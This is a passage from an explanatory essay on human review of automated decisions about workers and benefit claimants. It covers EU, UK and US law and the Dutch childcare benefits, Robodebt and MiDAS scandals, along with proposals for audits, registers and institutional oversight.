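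The information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK suggested that her credit was very good, but the firm's actual profile of her had led the operator to treat her as unable to afford the contract. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the firm should disclose. He said it should give her the data it held on her, the formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also said it should list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the firm had told her the truth.

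The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that a person needs an explanation because she can't usefully give her point of view on a decision, or contest it, without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore describe in plain language the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. It can't refuse because the calculation is complicated.

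The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The courier might learn, for example, that with three fewer late deliveries her score would have stayed below the dismissal threshold. Giving her a formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could understand neither.

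Like any counterfactual, such an answer could hide a mistake in her records. The Court treats checking the data as a separate right that lets her see her personal data and have errors corrected.

Companies often reply that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a firm that claims this must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much she can see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. CK therefore may not see everything the expert listed, but the firm can no longer make the final decision.

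The courier's right to this explanation is certain only if the decision was automated, and her employer will say that a manager made it. To get the explanation, she may first have to show that the manager considered only the score, which she may be unable to do without the explanation.

### Dismissal by a human being

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, avoids much of this argument for people who work through apps. Only a human may suspend or dismiss them (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026), and the company can't get around this rule by relying on consent or on the needs of the contract. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

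The directive is also more specific than the GDPR about the people who oversee the software. They must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This protection matters to a manager who suspects that rejecting too many scores will hurt his career.

The courier would get written reasons by the day her dismissal took effect. She could discuss the decision with a contact person and request a review, and the platform would have to answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision had infringed her rights, the platform would have to correct it, or compensate her if that was impossible.

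A court that read the words "by a human being" literally might still accept a decision made in thirty seconds, since the directive sets no minimum time either. The duty to give written reasons is probably a better safeguard, because a manager who knows only that the score was 87 has little to write and would have to open the file to find out more. But this safeguard is weaker now that a language model can write plausible reasons for the manager, as in Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings.

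Other parts of the directive apply before any dismissal. Platforms must explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing them. They may not monitor private conversations, track people off duty or predict who will join a union. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) also describes a presumption of employment, which applies when the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove that the courier is not an employee. If it can't, she also gets the protection against dismissal that her country gives employees.

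These rights depend on national laws, which the member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 met the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). This Hungarian report draws on EUobserver, which gives the same total (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted three, the same countries except Lithuania.

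Among the other countries, Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive, and around ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. Human Rights Watch suggests that some governments may be waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the directive as it did its rules on corporate sustainability.

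The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports that the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late countries to court, and in 2025 Germany was fined €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. But a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law implements it. Couriers in Tallinn should therefore be able to rely on the new rights against their platforms now, while those in Berlin still have to argue about what "solely" means.

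### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category includes systems for hiring, evaluating and dismissing workers, as well as many used for credit and public benefits. This category would normally include the courier's score. A simple rule that people wrote, such as dismissing anyone rated below 4.5, may not count as AI, but the GDPR would still apply.

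Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that reviewers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using such a system on them.

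These duties are harder to apply to a single thirty-second approval. The provider could satisfy much of Article 14 with a well-designed screen and good instructions, even if the manager ignored both. Article 26 is more useful to the courier, since a company that gives its managers half a minute per dismissal can hardly claim to support their oversight. But her complaint would have to be about how the company organises the work, and the Act gives her no right to have a better-supported manager reconsider her case.

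Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made about them. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand that the deployer clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

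Article 86 is not limited to "solely" automated decisions, so the courier could use it even though a manager clicked the button. She could find out how much the score affected her dismissal, then argue under the GDPR that nobody had really reviewed the decision. Article 86 alone would give her an explanation but would not reverse the dismissal.

She will have to wait for much of this. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as employment and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies would follow weren't ready. Article 86's starting date seems less clear because it is in a different chapter, though it depends on the same high-risk category.

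### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that phrase covers. The EU still leaves this test mostly to guidelines and courts.

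If the courier worked in Leeds, she would probably meet that test, because her manager did so little. But meeting it would give her less protection than in the EU, where the company would need one of the three exceptions. In Britain, the company can make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, unless it uses sensitive data. It must tell her about the decision and let her respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result.

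This approach is reasonable in that a lender can approve thousands of simple loans in seconds without having to prove that automation was necessary, and anyone it refuses can ask for a person to review the decision. It suits decisions that can be delayed or reversed with little harm, which excludes dismissals.

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply from January 2027 to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. They cover significant decisions in areas such as jobs, credit, housing and health care when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside the regulations if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

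The courier's manager fairly clearly doesn't meet this definition, because he analysed only the score. She would therefore be entitled to notice before the company used the system on her, and to information about its logic and how it affected the decision. She could also opt out of the automated process, unless the company offered an appeal to a qualified person with the power to overturn the result. But she couldn't sue under these regulations herself, since only the state's privacy agency and attorney general can enforce them.

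California has also tried to regulate dismissal directly. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. When an employer relied mainly on software, a human reviewer would have had to gather other relevant information, so looking only at a score would not have been enough. A later measure, SB 947, also addresses automated decisions at work and has a start date of July 2027.

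Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it before it took effect, and in 2026 turned to a new measure, SB 26-189. A court order affects enforcement of Colorado's rules, so people there can't safely assume that they can get help from the dates given in the statute.

### The thirty-second approval under each law

The table compares the five sets of rules whose tests differ most clearly.

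| Law | What triggers the right | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the person learns | How she can contest | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | Change the result after considering all relevant data, according to regulators | Which data the company used and how | Give her view, get human intervention, challenge the result | Data protection authorities, or the person in court |
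| Platform Work Directive | Automated management of platform work | Override the system without being punished for it | Written reasons for a dismissal or suspension | Request a review, with an answer in two weeks | National authorities and courts, once national law is in place |
| AI Act | A serious decision based on a high-risk system | Understand, disregard or reverse the output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complain to an authority, with no right to a new decision | Market surveillance authorities |
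| UK rules | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Take a meaningful part, which the Act leaves largely undefined | Information about the decision | Respond, get human intervention, challenge the result | The data protection regulator, or the person in court |
| California ADMT rules | A significant decision without the defined human involvement | Interpret the output, analyse other information, change the result | The system's logic and how it affected the decision | Opt out, or appeal to a person if the company offers that instead | The privacy agency and the attorney general |

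Under most of these laws, the courier's case depends on what her manager did in those thirty seconds, which she didn't see. The company will have a record that he approved the dismissal. It may also have a record of whether and when he opened her file, but she may not know to ask for it.

The GDPR helps her because it requires a company to be able to show that it complies. If the delivery company says that a human reviewed her case, a regulator or court can ask it to prove this. The AI Act will also require deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The company would find it hard to explain a log showing that the manager approved 40 dismissals in 20 minutes, but someone has to ask for the log before the company deletes it.

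## Which institutions can make human control effective?

A courier who gets the log in time may win her own case. But she won't learn how many other couriers were dismissed because of the same scoring system, and her employer can go on using it. In three well-known scandals over public benefits, a harmful rule stayed in force for years even though caseworkers, lawyers or judges had seen its effects.

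### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands who receive childcare allowance must pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax authority, which runs the scheme, required parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share to repay the whole year's allowance. A parent who was €500 short could owe €10,000. The authority labelled many of these parents fraudsters and refused to let them repay in instalments. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

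From 2013, software helped choose whom to investigate by giving applications a risk score, which was higher for applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told them why a score was high. Better information might have spared some parents an investigation, but it wouldn't have helped a parent who really was €500 short, because the rule required officials to take back everything.

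Several people could have stopped this. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had wronged one group of parents and owed them compensation, but her superiors set the advice aside. The national ombudsman criticised the same operation that year, but he could only make recommendations. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, could have rejected the all-or-nothing rule, but until October 2019 it accepted the authority's view that the law left no choice. It later admitted that it had taken too long to change its position. Politicians had little wish to intervene because many had demanded a crackdown after a Bulgarian gang's benefit fraud made headlines in 2013.

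The parents' lawyer, a few journalists and two members of parliament eventually forced the facts into the open. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used the income averaging that gave wrong results for seasonal workers such as fruit pickers. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the yearly income in her tax records gave her $500 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden $500 in each fortnight on benefits. If she couldn't explain the difference, the scheme treated her as owing the government money.

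According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, taking some of it from their tax refunds and bank accounts. The judge linked many documented deaths to the debts.

Robodebt removed officers from much of the process, but some of those who remained saw the problem. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, compliance officer Colleen Taylor began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk about averaging in early 2016. She retired in mid-2017 after her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people went unheeded, The Canberra Times reports, and a royal commission later found that she had been right.

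A tribunal also rejected income averaging in numerous cases. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income, even though it also had legal advice against the practice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed, among other remedies, publishing the tribunal's important rulings on benefits and making sure that senior officials saw them.

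The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into Robodebt in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that a senior official intentionally misled that investigation. She had raised concerns about averaging while colleagues were planning the scheme. But the ombudsman's office also failed to press the question of whether the scheme was lawful. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*, the royal commission found that the ombudsman's report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". A weak investigation may have been worse than none, because the government could cite it in the scheme's defence.

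Court action finally stopped Robodebt. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case, gave up relying on averaging alone, and faced a class action on behalf of hundreds of thousands of people. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the class action would probably never have happened if a law firm hadn't agreed to be paid only if it won. The government refunded the money and paid a $112 million settlement. After new evidence emerged, a judge approved a larger settlement in June 2026, with $475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the court's minimum figure for the unlawful debts.

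### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When a claimant and her employer described her work differently, the system sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't answer within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud. She then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from her wages.

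The agency later reviewed its decisions, and Robert Charette reported the results in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of 40,195 findings of fraud that the software had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44 per cent of those, nearly 10,000, were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped.

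Managers at Michigan's unemployment agency could have tested the system on old cases or stopped it when appeals began to succeed. But the penalties brought in a lot of money, which gave them a reason not to look closely. Lawyers for the claimants sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings of fraud that year. In 2022 Michigan's highest court held that the victims could seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

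Reviewing individual cases more carefully would have prevented many of Michigan's errors. It would have done less in Australia and the Netherlands, where the rule itself was wrong and officers did harm even when they followed it correctly. There, someone also needed to notice the pattern across thousands of cases and have the power to change the rule.

### Proof before use

Green's survey found little evidence that reviewers reliably catch a system's mistakes. He therefore proposes "institutional oversight," under which an agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would have to justify it in writing before using it on anyone.

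The justification starts with whether the algorithm should have any part in the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as predictive policing, however accurate the software becomes. For the rest, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, public tests, software can make most decisions alone, and too much human checking might make them worse. If it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without the software. Between these extremes, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the software only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

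The agency must also show that its human oversight works, and Green wants regulators to assume that it doesn't until the agency proves otherwise. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on lay people, then testing the staff who will do the job, and continuing to monitor them after launch. A benefits agency could give 40 officers 100 old files each, containing 20 known mistakes by the software, and allow two minutes per file. If the officers typically caught five of the 20, the agency couldn't say that their oversight would protect claimants.

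The public, or a body that answers to it, would then have to approve the published justification. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. National agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and explain their responses. If the system later failed, people would ask why the agency's leaders had adopted it, as well as why an officer had clicked "approve".

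MiDAS would probably have failed such a test within a few hundred cases. Publishing the plan for Robodebt might have stopped it, because outside lawyers would have asked what law allowed averaging. But a democratic vote offers less protection than Green seems to hope. Australia's cabinet approved the proposal that became Robodebt as part of the budget, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had misled another department during the preparation of the submission. The Dutch parliament wanted to be tough on fraud, so it might well have approved the risk model. The all-or-nothing rule might never have been reviewed, because officials could apply this reading of the law without any software.

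Publication therefore seems at least as important as the vote. Green hasn't tested the full procedure. It would work best where outsiders have the time and skill to read what the agency publishes.

### Three layers of oversight

Oversight also has to continue once a system is running. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into at least three layers: real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. People in each layer monitor the system, assess the risks, decide what to do and intervene, but they see different things.

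Real-time oversight lets a person correct a single output before it does harm. The officer who handles the boiler loan can open the sister's letter and keep the payment going. She can't tell whether the software makes the same mistake with other people's loans, because she sees only the cases on her own screen.

In systemic oversight, an analyst reviews many cases over days or weeks. He might notice that officers overturn a third of all flags on transfers between relatives, or that most flags fall on one ethnic group. He can have the software retrained or change the procedure. He probably never reads the letters, so he may not know why the flags are wrong until an officer tells him.

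Compliance oversight enforces the law and the deployer's contracts. A compliance officer can ask whether the agency has any legal power to treat an unexplained transfer as income. The other two may not think to ask this, since the software could be applying the agency's rule perfectly. She depends on them to learn what the software does in practice.

The framework lets people in one layer pass a warning to another, and in Robodebt control failed at this step. Taylor knew how averaging treated individuals, the tribunal's rulings showed that the problem recurred, and lawyers had advised that the practice was unlawful. Together they had enough information to stop the scheme. A fourth layer would have added little unless somebody had a duty to respond to the other three.

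Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template that organisations can fill in and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. The researchers have not yet measured whether organisations that use the template do less harm, although by their own definition oversight should be judged by that standard. They also warn that real-time monitoring may be impossible when many AI agents work together, in which case designers would have to limit in advance what the agents can do.

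### Registers, assessments and audits

Outsiders can't examine a system they don't know about. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch government later started a national one. American federal agencies publish an inventory of their uses of AI, which listed 3,611 for 2025, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). Registers depend on agencies to fill them in. The British government told its central departments to publish records of their algorithms in 2024, but the parliamentary committee that examines public spending counted only 33 records by January 2025. Agencies may also report that a human reviews each decision without reporting how often the reviewer changes one.

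Impact assessments make an agency think about harm before it uses an automated system. Since 2020, Canadian federal agencies have had to answer a questionnaire that assigns each system to one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision, which is the safeguard that Green doubts. In 2022 he found that no policy in his survey required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before using the algorithm.

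Audits can go further because someone other than the deployer checks the system, but their effectiveness depends largely on who decides what to audit. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish a summary. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders can't tell which of the other 373 were breaking it.

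In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines public spending, inspected nine algorithms that Dutch government bodies were using and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The court chose what to inspect itself, and it could not have learned this by waiting for the agencies to report themselves.

Australia's royal commission recommended a similar body, with power to monitor automated decisions for fairness and usability as well as technical faults. It also recommended that agencies publish their business rules so that independent experts could check them. The government accepted the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but it promised only to consider a legal framework and an audit agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Neither existed by April 2026, according to an opinion article in The New Daily.

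### Ombudsmen, unions and reviewers

An ombudsman can investigate a whole scheme without waiting for one claimant to win a case, and claimants don't have to pay. But the Dutch and Australian scandals show that an agency can ignore an ombudsman's recommendation or withhold information the investigation needs. The royal commission proposed a legal duty for departments to help the ombudsman, stronger powers to obtain information, and a log of communications with the department under investigation. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the ombudsman. A law could also require an agency to accept a recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing, which would make reports harder to ignore.

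Workers have a different kind of power because the deployer needs their cooperation. In Germany, an employer generally can't introduce technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance unless the staff's elected works council agrees or an arbitration panel approves it. In the United States, the Teamsters union's contract with the delivery company UPS has long limited dismissals based only on vehicle-tracking data. Such an agreement protects drivers before anything goes wrong, even if they don't understand the software.

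A union can also pay for a case that its members couldn't afford. Teachers in Houston sued over a secret formula that rated them by their pupils' test scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the case go ahead because the teachers had no way to check their ratings, and the school district then agreed not to dismiss teachers over ratings they couldn't verify.

Benefit claimants have no works council, and the officers' representatives may not share the claimants' interests. Green wants agencies to track when officers overrule the software, partly to look for racial disparities. A works council could reasonably object that this is surveillance of the officers. But both groups gain if the officers negotiate ten minutes per case instead of two.

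Time is of little use to reviewers who lack authority. Taylor had the skill to spot the problem and was willing to act, but she couldn't suspend the scheme. The New Daily's article describes newer automated assessments in which even a reviewer or tribunal can only order the system to make the decision again. If that is accurate, they can't correct a wrong decision themselves.

Agencies could give reviewers more power by changing what happens during a dispute. The royal commission said that officials should generally not collect a debt while it is under review or in dispute. Under such a rule, claimants keep their money while the agency resolves an officer's doubt or a claimant's objection, so the agency has a reason to answer promptly. The commission also wanted agencies to consult frontline staff on new programmes and respond to their criticism. An agency could go further and suspend a rule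 after a set number of similar staff complaints, until someone outside the programme has reviewed it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn from the benefits scandal when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to examine more closely. MIT Technology Review, the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project in 2025.

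The city took unusual care. It chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not nationality, gender or age. When it flagged an application, a caseworker investigated, and the flag did not automatically lead to a refusal. The city hired outside experts, tested the model for bias, and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead.

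In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background too often. The developers reduced this bias by giving some past cases more weight in the training data. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did without being clearly better at finding real problems. The city had wanted a fairer system that investigated fewer people, so it dropped Smart Check that November, after spending about €500,000.

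The trial showed that a model that had passed its bias tests on old data behaved differently with new applicants, which none of the earlier safeguards had revealed. The city compared the model with the people it would assist, had decided beforehand what counted as success, and was willing to write off the money. This is fairly close to what Green proposes, and it shows that his first stage can stop a bad system early. The outcome gives less support to public participation, because the people most likely to be investigated had objected before the trial, and the city acted on the trial's results rather than on their objections.

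Dropping the model didn't make the caseworkers fair. They still choose whom to investigate, and the city would have to keep checking their choices for bias to know whether applicants are better off.

### The price of caution

All of this takes money and time. In Caputo's example from American environmental law, officials took three years to change one number in the limit for fine-particle pollution. They had to process 700,000 comments, and the introduction to the rule ran to 200 pages. He argues that each layer of procedure makes some decisions easier to review but government as a whole harder to understand. An agency with six overlapping assessments for each algorithm might protect nobody, since few outsiders would read them.

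Delay also hurts people who would gain from automation. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a month and takes 30 days to decide each one, and good software could approve 600 of them immediately. If reviewing the software took a year, 7,200 people would wait a month for money they were entitled to. Their wait doesn't cause a scandal, because nobody can trace it to a machine's mistake. Defendants whom an accurate, fair model would have released from jail are in the same position.

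This objection is strongest against a single procedure for every system. Software that can only approve claims can waste public money, but it can't take away money a claimant needs for rent, so a short trial with random checks may be enough. Software that stops payments or accuses people of fraud should go through the full procedure. Green himself would require it only for uses whose stakes are above a certain threshold. A few hundred test cases would also have cost little compared with the bill for Robodebt, which was supposed to save money.

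Audits can easily become a formality, because a deployer that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient one. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor, picking the sample of cases and publishing the error rates. It would also need the power to stop the system, because otherwise the deployer could publish an alarming audit and keep using the system.

### Leaving the software out

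An agency can also decide not to automate. Green points out that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean keeping things as they are. The Dutch authority could have asked parents only for the amount they were short. Australia could have asked employers for payslips before claiming a debt, though this would have needed more staff and recovered less money. Neither improvement required better software, and an agency that starts by comparing two algorithms may never consider changes like these.

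This option is most attractive when the agency doesn't know what it is trying to predict. In Amsterdam, "deserves investigation" partly reflected the judgments of earlier caseworkers, so a model trained on their files could repeat their mistakes. The option is less attractive when people are slow and inconsistent at a task with a clear right answer, such as adding up pension contributions. Refusing to automate such tasks would take up time that officers could better spend on claimants with complicated lives.

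### Using AI to check the state

Caputo thinks AI could also make officials easier to oversee. Agencies need expertise to handle complex problems, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Earlier reforms tried to solve this by requiring more procedures and more records, which people then had to read. He argues that AI could read the records instead, translate technical passages into plain language and find the assumptions a decision depends on.

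He proposes three changes to American law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A significant update to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies, so the agency would have to repeat the public process. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards.

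The second proposal would help people who now face a threshold that can change overnight. If a benefits agency retrained its fraud model and twice as many claimants began to lose money, the agency couldn't describe the change as routine maintenance. The third proposal carries more risk. If courts reward agencies for having audits, agencies will want audits they can pass, and New York's experience with hiring tools suggests that some deployers will do very little when they define their own duties. Caputo asks for set standards, so the risk depends largely on who sets them.

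AI might have helped in Australia by reading thousands of tribunal rulings and reporting that the tribunal kept rejecting the same averaging calculation. With access to the rulings, a charity or law firm could have done this for claimants long before enough of them found each other to bring a class action. But senior officials already had legal advice against averaging, and one of them misled the ombudsman. An AI system that summarised the files they chose to hand over would have produced a clear but incomplete account.
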